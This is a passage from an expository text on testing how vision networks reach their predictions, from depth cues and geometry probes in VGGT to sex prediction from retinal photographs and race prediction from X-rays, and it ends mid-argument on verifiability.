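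Rendered scenes and pasted cars look artificial, but experimenters can sometimes change a real scene instead. The HAMMER collection contains photographs from a camera on a robot arm, which repeated the same movement with objects on a table and with the table empty. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 371 pairs of these photographs, with and without the objects, to test 11 current networks that predict distances in metres. They counted a photograph as a failure if the predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of its pixels.

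The networks failed on an average of 49% of the photographs when the table was empty and 30% when it had objects on it. Adding objects reduced the error in the overall scale of the scene for ten of the 11 networks. The improvement was almost the same on the background pixels alone, so the objects changed the estimated scale of the whole scene.

Adding objects made every network predict shorter distances, by roughly 11 to 19%. Most had overestimated distances on the empty table, so their predictions improved. The eleventh network had already underestimated distances, and its error grew. This suggests a more complicated explanation than networks using familiar objects to judge scale. Jiang and colleagues also point out that objects add texture and shape to the picture, so the experiment can't show that the objects' familiar size was responsible. Replacing them with half-size copies would test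 this more directly.

Another comparison used recordings of boards with and without posters. All 11 networks had a larger average scale error with the posters, and nearly always underestimated the distance. But the camera moved differently between the recordings, so the posters may not have caused the larger error. The HAMMER result is stronger evidence, even with only six scenes, because the robot repeated the same viewpoints.

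### Limits of controlled changes

A controlled experiment tests only the cues that someone thought to vary. Van Dijk and de Croon decided in advance that size and position were the most likely cues in KITTI, and discovered that shadows mattered only after MonoDepth missed a fridge. Attribution maps can suggest other cues to test. For example, Hu and colleagues' masks highlighted the vanishing point in street scenes, which suggests an experiment that moves the horizon. A viewer's surprise at a map can be a good reason to run such an experiment, though it is weak grounds for rejecting the map.

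Edited pictures can also mislead in the same way as pictures with missing pixels, because the network may respond to their strangeness. Van Dijk and de Croon's control pictures reduce this worry, since three of the four networks estimated distance well when a pasted car's size and position matched. The controls don't remove it, because half-size cars don't appear in ordinary traffic, and a network might normally use size but disregard it when it clashes with position.

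The isolated scenes raise a similar doubt. Depth Anything V2 got the depth order right in 96% of Liu and colleagues' 99 real photographs with one intended cue, but in only about 65% of the rendered ones. The real photographs may have contained cues the experimenters failed to remove, or the rendered pictures may have been too unlike the model's training data.

Some cues can't be changed without changing others. To add the perspective of the ground to their scenes, Liu and colleagues had to raise the camera until the ground was visible, which also changed the height of the objects in the picture. Even when a cue can be changed alone, its effect may depend on other cues, as with DPT's use of size. Eight cues that are each present or absent have 256 combinations. Liu and colleagues tested 36 of them, each cue alone and all 28 pairs, which is unusually thorough.

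Averages can also hide opposite responses. If halving a car's size increased the estimated distance by 2 metres in half of the photographs and reduced it by 2 metres in the rest, the average would not change. The spread of the estimates would reveal this, but van Dijk and de Croon show the spread only for MonoDepth. Even if the responses were consistent, the average would describe the network's general behaviour and might not apply to an unusual photograph.

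To explain a single prediction, the experimenter has to edit the photograph it was made from. For the wall at 4.2 metres, they could shrink the chair without moving its feet and see whether the predicted distance to the wall changes. If it does, and a control edit of similar extent doesn't change it, the chair's size probably influenced this prediction, whether or not a viewer thinks a chair is reasonable evidence. If the predicted distance stays the same, the network could still be using the chair's position, or it might use the size only when another cue is missing.

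A network's output also doesn't show everything the network represents about a scene. When misleading cues led Zou and Marttinen's models to the wrong answer, the correct depth order could often still be read from their internal activations.

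## Comparing a network's internal representations with measured geometry

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute on the way to its output. To read something from them, such as which of two objects is closer, a researcher trains a probe, a much smaller model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from one layer's activations. The original network stays unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, that layer contains information about the quantity.

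In geometry, the correct value comes from a laser scanner or from the program that drew the scene. Researchers can therefore score a claim such as "layer 14 represents how the two cameras are placed" in pixels, without having to judge whether it looks plausible.

### A rule that links two photographs

A point in one photograph could lie anywhere along its line of sight. A second camera, standing somewhere else, sees that line of sight as a line across its own picture, the epipolar line. The same point must appear somewhere on it. If the point is at $x = (u, v, 1)$ in the first picture and at $x' = (u', v', 1)$ in the second, the rule is

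$$x'^{\top} F x = 0.$$

$F$ is the fundamental matrix, a table of three by three numbers. Multiplying it by $x$ gives the coefficients of the epipolar line, and the equation states that $x'$ lies on that line. The matrix depends only on the cameras:

$$F = K'^{-\top} [t]_{\times} R\, K^{-1}$$

Here $R$ is the rotation between the cameras, $t$ is the shift between them ($[t]_\times$ is the matrix that takes the cross product with $t$), and $K$ and $K'$ contain their focal lengths and image centres. If the second camera has only moved sideways and the cameras are otherwise identical, then up to a constant factor

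$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the rule reduces to $v' = v$. A chair leg in row 200 of the first picture must be in row 200 of the second, however far away the chair is.

The usual measure of how badly a pair of points breaks the rule is the Sampson error:

$$d^2 = \frac{(x'^{\top} F x)^2}{(Fx)_1^2 + (Fx)_2^2 + (F^{\top}x')_1^2 + (F^{\top}x')_2^2}$$

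If the chair leg is in row 200 of one picture and row 203 of the other, then $d^2 = 9/2$ and $d$ is about 2.1 pixels. This distance is the smallest combined shift that would put both points in the same row, with each point moving 1.5 pixels.

### Reading the rule from three networks

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Data Priors in VGGT*, looked for this rule inside networks that reconstruct a scene from several photographs in a single pass. They studied VGGT first, then DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3. VGGT is trained to predict camera positions, depth maps and point tracks, but not the fundamental matrix itself.

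VGGT has 24 layers that compare the photographs with each other. It processes the patches of each photograph along with a camera token, a set of activations from which its last stage calculates the camera's position. Bratulić and colleagues trained a separate two-layer probe on the camera tokens at each layer, using the squared Sampson error as the penalty. The pictures were renderings of objects from the ShapeNet collection, with focal lengths from 24 to 100 millimetres and camera pairs up to 120 degrees apart. The test pictures included kinds of object absent from the training pictures.

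The error begins to drop suddenly around layer 12, in the middle of the network, falls most sharply at layers 13 and 14, and continues to fall towards the end. The probes' matrices also came close to having one singular value of zero, as a true fundamental matrix always does. Their smallest singular value was about 0.00025 times the largest, although nothing in the probes' training required this.

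Success in the last layers is not very surprising, because VGGT calculates the camera positions and focal lengths from the final camera token, and the fundamental matrix follows from those by the formula above. The sudden change in the middle layers is more informative because it suggests where to look for the calculation.

For each patch in one photograph, Bratulić and colleagues found the patch in the other photograph with the highest attention weight in those layers, and checked whether the two showed the same part of the object. A random guess among the 1,369 patches would almost never be right. Several of VGGT's attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights) matched patches well in layers 10 to 16, just before the probes' error fell.

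In Depth Anything 3, the matching also appeared in the middle layers. This held for the small, large and giant versions, both on the rendered objects and on two collections of real photographs, ETH3D and DTU. In DUSt3R, the matching was strongest in the early layers and declined towards the end. The three networks solve similar problems and all match points, but not all at the same stage.

### Units that respond to a range of depth

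A researcher can sometimes compare a single unit with measured depth, without training a probe. You, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, divided the distances in a collection of photographs into 64 ranges and calculated each unit's average response to the pixels in each range. They defined the unit's depth selectivity as

$$DS = \frac{|R_{\max}| - \bar{R}_{\text{rest}}}{|R_{\max}| + \bar{R}_{\text{rest}}},$$

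where $R_{\max}$ is the unit's strongest average response and $\bar{R}_{\text{rest}}$ is the average size of its responses to the other 63 ranges. A unit with a response of 3 to one range and an average of 1 to the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. Random responses between zero and some maximum give about 1/3, because the others average about half of the largest.

The measure misses some units that encode depth well. If a unit's response rises in equal steps from 1 in the nearest range to 64 in the farthest, the other responses average 32, and its selectivity is $(64 - 32)/(64 + 32)$, which is also 1/3. The unit's response identifies the distance range, yet the unit scores no better than a random one. Selectivity detects only one way of representing depth, so a low score doesn't show that depth is missing.

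The average selectivity on the NYU test photographs was 0.43 and 0.47 in two versions of an existing depth network. You, Tsai and colleagues then retrained the networks with an added reward for each unit that responded mainly to a range of depths they had assigned to it. In the table, accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| | Selectivity | Accuracy | Accuracy after overwriting the units |
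|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 version, ordinary | 0.43 | 84.9% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-50 version, trained for selectivity | 0.75 | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| SENet-154 version, ordinary | 0.47 | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| SENet-154 version, trained for selectivity | 0.77 | 88.2% | 92.7% |

Accuracy rose slightly in both versions. In a stronger network it fell slightly, from 88.5% to between 88.0% and 88.2% on NYU and from 96.3% to between 95.9% and 96.1% on KITTI, depending on which layer they trained for selectivity.

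The last column comes from a test of whether the later layers rely on these units. You, Tsai and colleagues replaced each unit's response at every pixel with that unit's average response to the true depth there. The selective networks became much more accurate, so their later layers use the depth information in these units. The ordinary networks became less accurate, even though the replacement values were based on the true depth. Their units probably carry other information that the later layers need, and averaging removes it. You, Tsai and colleagues say the selective networks gained more than the ordinary ones, which understates the contrast.

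An earlier test on one ordinary network gave a more favourable result. When the researchers switched off its 128 units one by one, accuracy fell faster if they started with the most depth-selective units. So these units matter in ordinary networks too, but they do more than signal depth.

None of this identifies what in the picture the network used to estimate depth. In one example, an adversarial attack made a network assign the wrong distance to part of a picture, and the unit for that distance was active in the same region. You, Tsai and colleagues say this activity explains the mistake. The activity locates the mistake inside the network, but the unit would be active there whatever had misled the network.

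### Probing for depth cues

*DepthCues* tests more directly for the evidence behind depth judgments, because it probes networks for the cues that people use. The correct answers for its six tasks come from annotations or from a rendering program.

| Cue | What the probe has to find |
|---|---|
| Height in the picture | The horizon line |
| Light and shadow | Whether a shadow belongs to an object |
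| One object hiding another | Whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | The vanishing point |
| Size | Which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture | Which of two areas of a textured surface is closer |

The researchers answered about 95% of a random sample correctly. They also trained probes on only pixel coordinates, instead of a model's activations, to check that the outlines marking the objects didn't reveal the answers.

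Depth Anything V2 ranked first on average among the 20 models. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, whose training includes no depth measurements, were in the top five. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came last. No model was strong on all six cues. On texture, the three models trained on several views of the same scene all ranked in the top four, perhaps because that training rewards attention to fine surface detail.

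Models that did well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well, but their cue scores had little relation to how well they classified ImageNet photographs, so the scores are less likely to merely reflect general quality. In a direct test, a simple probe using DINOv2's activations predicted depth accurately at 87.8% of pixels. Extra training on the six tasks lowered this to 87.1%, but combining the old and new activations gave a modest gain, to 88.5%. Adding random numbers instead of the new activations gave 87.6%, so the gain didn't come just from a larger input.

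A model could score perfectly on one of these tasks without being good at judging depth. For example, a model that recognises a car and a pedestrian can tell which is larger without using their sizes to judge distance. Depth Anything V2's first place is also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results on isolated scenes, where its small version ordered objects no better than chance when overlap was the only cue.

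### Information that a network doesn't use

Suppose a depth network has two activations that estimate the distance to the wall, $a$ from the texture of the floor and $b$ from the perspective. Both equal 4.2, and the output is

$$Z = 1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b.$$

A probe on $b$ would recover the correct distance across many photographs, even though the network's output does not depend on $b$. Setting $b$ to zero shows this, because the output stays at 4.2 metres.

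Another problem is that a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. The pixels of two photographs contain enough information to estimate a fundamental matrix, and a large enough probe could learn to do so without the network's help. Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, reduced this risk in a study of a DUSt3R variant by giving their probe the activations of only one patch at a time. The probe can't compare a single patch with anything, so if it places the patch correctly relative to the other camera, the network must already have made the comparison. To get interpretable results, they still needed non-linear probes, which can do some calculation of their own.

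Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing its activations and observing the output. They can switch off particular units, or remove only what a linear probe could read, a technique that *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) describes. Bratulić and colleagues switched off attention heads in VGGT. When they removed middle-layer heads that matched points well, the Sampson error became so large that they regard it as complete failure. Removing two such heads in a single layer was enough for a measurable effect, while removing heads in early or late layers did little.

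A whole head may serve several functions, so they also blocked only part of its attention. Blocking attention only between matching patches and their immediate neighbours still did damage, though less. Blocking only the exact matches sometimes had no clear effect, which they attribute to the model using neighbouring patches instead. These results suggest that the matching itself matters. Comparing these heads with others in the same middle layers that don't match points would strengthen the evidence, since early and late layers differ from the middle ones in many other ways.

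Stary and colleagues tested a plausible interpretation of their network and found it was wrong. In one layer, four of the twelve heads attended to the same few patches almost regardless of which patch the query came from. One would expect this if those patches stored the camera's position and distributed it to the rest of the picture. But when the researchers blocked them, the network placed the two views relative to each other as well as before. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers studying language models first accepted intuitive attention patterns as explanations and later required interventions.

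The answer also depends on which output is examined. In *RegimeVGGT*, You, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make VGGT faster, so they measured what a probe could read and what happened when they scrambled part of the attention calculation. Both measurements pointed to layers 11 to 18. Skipping the comparison between photographs in the deepest layers preserved the reconstructed surfaces but ruined the estimated camera positions. Bratulić and colleagues had found that removing a few late heads had little effect, so removing only a few heads can miss a function that many heads share.

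Measured depth can also help choose which patches to remove. You, Lyu and colleagues ranked patches by how hard their true depth was to predict from simple properties of the flat picture. In scenes with a lot of three-dimensional structure, removing the top 10% disrupted VGGT's depth output 2.1 times as much as removing random patches. It also disrupted the output more than removing the patches with the strongest edges.

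### Matches that are no longer visible

VGGT could match points and still rely on more than geometry. Bratulić and colleagues placed white patches over parts of one photograph, hiding the matches for points still visible in the other. On average, about half of the heads that had found the right location still found it. The Sampson error grew only slightly for VGGT, but clearly for methods that estimate the matrix from explicitly matched points.

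They suggest that VGGT fills the gap using what it learned about scenes in training, and call this undesirable in a reconstruction tool because a hidden surface could have any shape. But VGGT may not need learned knowledge of objects to do this. The cameras were only 10 to 25 degrees apart, so a network could estimate where a covered patch belongs from the visible patches around it. Repeating the test with cameras further apart would make that estimate harder.

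VGGT failed when identical bottles stood in a circle under symmetrical lighting. This failure is reassuring because those photographs don't determine the answer. With uneven lighting, VGGT could use the shadows to tell the views apart, but the classical methods could not.

### What an intervention leaves open

Editing activations raises the same difficulty as blacking out pixels. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Some of these changes are harmless because the later layers don't respond to them. Others activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting behaviour is weak evidence of how the network ordinarily works. This could also partly explain why You, Tsai and colleagues' ordinary networks got worse when given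 the correct depth.

A cut that has no effect is also ambiguous. If the output in the earlier example were the larger of $a$ and $b$, setting either to zero would leave it at 4.2 metres, and an experimenter who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing them together solves this for two activations, but VGGT has 384 heads in the layers that compare photographs, which is too many to test in every combination.

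Even a clear effect doesn't show a network's whole method. Bratulić and colleagues think VGGT probably mixes matched points, learned shortcuts and some form of geometric calculation, and they don't claim that it carries out any particular textbook algorithm.

### Someone has to define the quantity first

Each of these studies began with a quantity people already knew how to calculate. Computer vision researchers used the fundamental matrix long before VGGT. *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (2026) read from VGGT's activations whether two photographs show part of the same scene. The researchers had chosen overlap in advance and had correct answers to train on.

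A researcher studying the network that puts the wall at 4.2 metres could train probes for the horizon, the vanishing point or the camera's tilt, then edit the activations to see whether the estimate changes. But the network may rely on some regularity of rooms that nobody has identified, perhaps a relation between ceiling brightness and room size. Researchers can't train a probe for that regularity until someone thinks of it and finds a way to measure it.

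## Predictions that no person can make

An attribution map can suggest something to measure even when nobody can judge whether the map is right. Researchers have tested several such suggestions about how networks distinguish men's eyes from women's.

### Sex from a retinal photograph

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted several things that doctors hadn't thought these photographs could reveal, including the patient's sex, for which the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.97. This means that if one photograph is picked at random from the men and one from the women, there is a 97% chance that the network rates the man's as more likely to be male. Guessing would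 give 50%.

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues gave 26 ophthalmologists the same kind of task (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*). Each tried to pick the man's photograph in 100 pairs, and they were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The photographs came from different patients, but the two figures measure the same thing, so the gap between 51.6% and the network's 97% fairly indicates how much the network detects that doctors don't.

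Poplin and colleagues made their maps with soft attention, in which a network learns to weight parts of the photograph as it makes its prediction. They trained separate, smaller networks for this, so the maps don't explain the networks that reached 0.97. Ophthalmologists who didn't know what each network predicted looked at 100 photographs with their maps and noted which structures the maps highlighted.

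For age, smoking and systolic blood pressure, the maps highlighted the blood vessels, which Poplin and colleagues found encouraging. For sex, they mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Nobody knew which part of the eye to expect for sex, so the highlighted disc gave no reason for confidence or concern. The maps also didn't show whether the network was responding to the disc's size, colour or shape.

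Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reached an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many training photographs.

### From a map to fourteen measurements

Delavari and colleagues used explanations only as a source of ideas. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public collection, while a network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

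They then looked at Guided Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. They also looked at pictures made by feature visualisation, which gradually alters a photograph to raise the network's score for one sex. This gave the "male" versions thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. The optic disc and the vessels have some of the strongest edges in a retinal photograph, so the method might highlight them for almost any network. This would be a serious objection if the maps were the evidence, but here they only suggest hypotheses, and those suggested by misleading maps would mostly fail when tested.

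The researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses, each naming a quantity and the direction of the difference. One was that the area around the optic disc is darker in men. To measure it, they shifted each photograph's grey values so that they averaged 0.5, and then took the average over a ring around the disc:

$$B = \frac{\sum_{x,y} P_{x,y}\, G_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} P_{x,y}}$$

$G$ is the grey value of a pixel, and $P$ is 1 inside the ring and 0 outside it. Software traced the vessels and counted their branches and junctions.

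They tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs, then used another 400 to retest nine that had passed. The effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Hypothesis | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men have a larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
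| Men have a darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Men have more vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Men have more vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Men have a greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the lower quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
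| Vessels cover more of the whole photograph in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Women have a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

Every effect shrank, and the size of the optic disc is the most instructive failure. It fitted the maps and was highly significant in the first sample (p < 0.0001), so the researchers would have reported a discovery if they had stopped there. Choosing the hypotheses that do best in a small sample favours those that chance has exaggerated. Several of the measurements also overlap, so one unusual sample can make many of them look promising at once.

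The confirmed differences are modest too. If the counts follow bell curves, a man's eye has more vessel junctions than a woman's in only about 58% of pairs. The counts of junctions and branches are almost identical, so they are hardly separate findings. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had named the directions beforehand, but with two-sided tests, vessel length and vessel coverage would not have met the usual 5% threshold.

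These measurements are evidence about eyes, but they don't establish what the network used. The network may never have responded to the number of branches, even though that number differs between the sexes. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove some branches from a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

### How much remains unexplained

*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) instead combines 42 measurements that eye doctors already knew, such as vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. In people over 40, the combination identified sex correctly 80.4% of the time. The researchers measured an area at the fovea because attention maps had highlighted it.

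They compare this with a network accuracy of 97% and conclude that the features behind the network's predictions remain elusive. But that figure was an AUC of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% if the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width. The gap is therefore probably smaller than they suggest, though the two studies also used very different groups of people. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, an earlier paper on the same measurements, reports 77.9% for young adults as an AUC, but Yamashita and colleagues report the same figure as an accuracy.

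Some measured differences agree across studies. Yamashita and colleagues found the area around the disc greener in women, and Delavari and colleagues found it brighter in women. These may be the same difference, because the usual conversion of colour to grey gives green the most weight.

In a follow-up study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. The maps highlighted the macula (the area around the fovea) in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, but say this still needs validation.

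The difference may come from the class being explained rather than from the eyes. Each map explains the predicted class, and the researchers looked only at correct predictions, so every woman's eye had a "female" map and every man's eye had a "male" one. Making both maps for every eye would show whether the pattern depends on the eye or the class. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a review, reports that several studies never formally tested whether the regions their maps highlighted correspond to meaningful damage.

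### Race from X-rays

Researchers have looked for something visible in X-rays that explains how networks predict a patient's race, and have not found it. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which they say human experts can't do. They treat race as a social category and ask what in the image could reveal it. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98.

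The table shows their main attempts to explain this. The groups compared differ slightly from row to row.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chest X-ray | 0.95–0.99 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.93–0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest parts, such as bone, evened out | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
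| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with one ninth of the picture removed | 0.90–0.91 |
| One ninth of the picture on its own | 0.60–0.88 |

In another experiment, the researchers used filters that kept either the broad shapes or the fine detail. Networks given only the broad shapes did well until the pictures were obviously blurred. Networks given only the fine detail did well even when so little remained that radiologists couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray. Because these networks were trained on the filtered pictures, the results show that both the broad shapes and the fine detail contain information a network can use. They don't show which a network uses when it has both. Remove-and-retrain tests have the same limitation.

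Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps and found no region that consistently explained the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC only slightly, and it stayed above 0.86. If almost any part of an X-ray is enough for the prediction, no small set of pixels is necessary, and a map with a single bright spot would be misleading wherever the spot was.

Banerjee and colleagues mostly tested possible causes one at a time, and they acknowledge that many could act together. About 55 unrelated clues, each with an AUC of only 0.60, would together reach 0.97 (again assuming bell curves of equal width), even though each would look nearly useless in a table like this one.

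They also found that networks trained to detect disease contained information about race. A new final layer, trained on those networks' activations, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They conclude that such networks probably use race in their decisions, but this kind of probe shows only that the information is present. They also warn, with better support, that if a network misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays couldn't tell. An auditor could still find the problem by using patients' records to compare error rates between racial groups, without knowing what the network responds to.

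### Editing a picture to change the prediction

Maps show where a network responds but not what it responds to. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) addressed this with their method, StylEx, which produces counterfactual images. These show how a photograph would look if one of its properties were different.

1. Train a classifier, and continue only if it predicts well.
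2. Train a generator, a network that produces realistic pictures of the same kind. It learns to copy each photograph so that the classifier scores the copy like the original, which encourages it to keep the details the classifier needs.
3. Change the generator's internal settings one at a time, and record how the classifier's prediction changes.
4. Take the settings with the largest effects, and show experts the pictures with each one turned up and down.

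The effect of setting $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = C\big(G(s + \beta \sigma_k e_k)\big) - C\big(G(s)\big).$$

$C$ is the classifier's predicted probability, $G$ is the generator, and $s$ is the settings that reproduce the photograph. Setting $k$ changes by a fixed number $\beta$ times $\sigma_k$, the amount by which it normally varies, and $e_k$ means that no other setting changes. The prediction doesn't have to flip. To find settings that mattered across many photographs, the researchers counted the photographs in which the probability changed by more than 0.15.

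For the kit foxes and red foxes, a counterfactual image could show the ears becoming more pointed or the fur changing colour, which the maps couldn't show.

An expert panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists interpreted the changes. Some matched what doctors already knew. For cataracts, one setting added the spokes that doctors look for in the lens, and for abnormal chest X-rays, another enlarged the heart. These results suggest that the method can find real features, at least when they are easy to see.

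For low haemoglobin, which doctors normally measure in blood, one setting made the patient's eyeliner thicker and denser. The same change raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably learned to associate make-up with women, who are more likely to have low haemoglobin. Like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, this case was easy to judge, because anyone can recognise eyeliner and knows that it doesn't affect the blood.

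Other changes were much harder to interpret. In chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. A high collarbone is typical of X-rays taken at a hospital bedside. The panel expected these to be more common among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates, so a high collarbone should have raised the probability. The experts then noted that the bedside X-rays in the training data included relatively more White patients. This explanation may be right, but it also shows how easily experts can explain either result.

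Even describing a change can be difficult. The classifier was more likely to call certain chest X-rays abnormal. The paper's abstract describes these X-rays as underexposed, but its results section describes them as overexposed and darker. For some other changes, the experts could see a difference but couldn't say what it was.

When a model predicted sex from retinal photographs, the vessels beneath the retina became more visible as the prediction became more male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel wondered whether the men and women in the data differed in pigmentation or eyeball length. Eyeball length is a reasonable candidate because Yamashita and colleagues found that, in both sexes, people with more "male" retinas also had longer eyes.

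A counterfactual image is stronger evidence about the classifier than a map because changing the picture changes the prediction. But the generator may also alter details that nobody notices, and large changes can make the picture unrealistic. Adding eyeliner to a real photograph, or removing it, would be a cleaner test, much like pasting a car into a street scene.

### From an explanation to a tested claim

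The retinal studies suggest a procedure for predictions that people can't check.

1. Use maps or counterfactual images to collect ideas.
2. Turn each idea into a named feature that someone could measure without having seen the explanation.
3. Measure the feature in pictures that played no part in training the network or forming the idea.
4. Repeat the successful tests on new data, allowing for the number of features tested.

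The optic disc explanation reached the last step but failed there. The search in X-rays did not get past the first step, and the eyeliner explanation got as far as a named feature.

A feature can pass all four steps and still be a confounder. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 women at a clinic and 50 of the 1,000 men have low haemoglobin. Half of the women with low haemoglobin wear eyeliner, as do half of the women without it, and none of the men do.

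| | People | Low haemoglobin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With eyeliner | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Without eyeliner | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| Women without eyeliner | 500 | 100 | 20% |

People wearing eyeliner are twice as likely to have low haemoglobin, and a second clinic with similar patients would confirm this, but the difference disappears when only women are compared. New data protects against chance, while comparing people within groups protects against confounders that the researchers have thought of. For example, Delavari and colleagues compared healthy eyes from men and women of similar age, but had no information about ethnicity.

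### Teaching people a feature they didn't know

A researcher can also test a proposed feature by teaching it to people. After measuring how well the ophthalmologists could tell men's eyes from women's, Delavari and colleagues gave them about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the confirmed differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. They then judged another 100 pairs without feedback. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did the same.

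| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

When people check an explanation by eye, it can succeed by agreeing with what they already believe. This was impossible here because neither group could do the task before training. The right answers came from patient records, whereas in forward simulation they come from the network, so a false description of men's eyes should not have helped. The experts did no better than the beginners, which also suggests that they weren't relying on earlier knowledge.

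Delavari and colleagues compare this with determining the sex of day-old chicks, which was thought to take long experience. Once researchers had found a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, beginners quickly learned to do it as well as professionals.

The retinal study had no group that practised with feedback but wasn't told about the features, so some of the improvement may have come from the 50 practice pairs. If so, the participants learned something real about eyes, but not necessarily the features the researchers described. A group taught false features and given the same practice would show how much the descriptions contributed.

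The trained participants came close to the AUC of the network that had inspired the hypotheses (0.73 on similar photographs) but stayed far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' network. Doctors still don't know most of what the best network detects.

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract concepts from it that appeared to be new to people. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using positions that illustrated them, and all four became better at solving such positions.

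Four people is a very small sample. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. Players might also improve just from practising on similar positions. But recruiting hundreds of top grandmasters isn't possible, and weaker players might fail to learn a concept that is real.

If the solution to a chess position is the move AlphaZero would play, then better scores show that the grandmasters have learned to predict AlphaZero. Showing that the move is good requires separate evidence, such as the results of games that continue from it.

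Failure to learn the concept would be harder to interpret than success, because the concept might be wrong, or it might be real but impossible for people to use. If a network recognises race from dozens of faint textures, even a complete and accurate explanation would probably not enable a radiologist to do the same.

### Explanations that help people check the answer

Teaching takes time, and most people who receive an explanation have to decide immediately whether to accept a prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help with that decision only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. An explanation that describes the model's reasoning but doesn't help with verification won't improve the decision. The paper also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, which would account for the disappointing results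 of many studies.

If a model predicts "dog" for a photograph with a small dog in one corner, and the map highlights that corner, the viewer can look there and see the dog. The map helps the viewer check the prediction even if it is unfaithful to how the network found the dog. If a model predicts a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, a map that highlights the optic disc may be perfectly faithful, but a doctor who hasn't been trained for this task still can't tell from the disc whether the patient is a man.

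Verification has to be quite accurate before it improves on a good model. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $q$. A person rejects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones, and gives the opposite answer whenever they reject. Together, they are right with probability

$$q(1 - f) + (1 - q)c.$$

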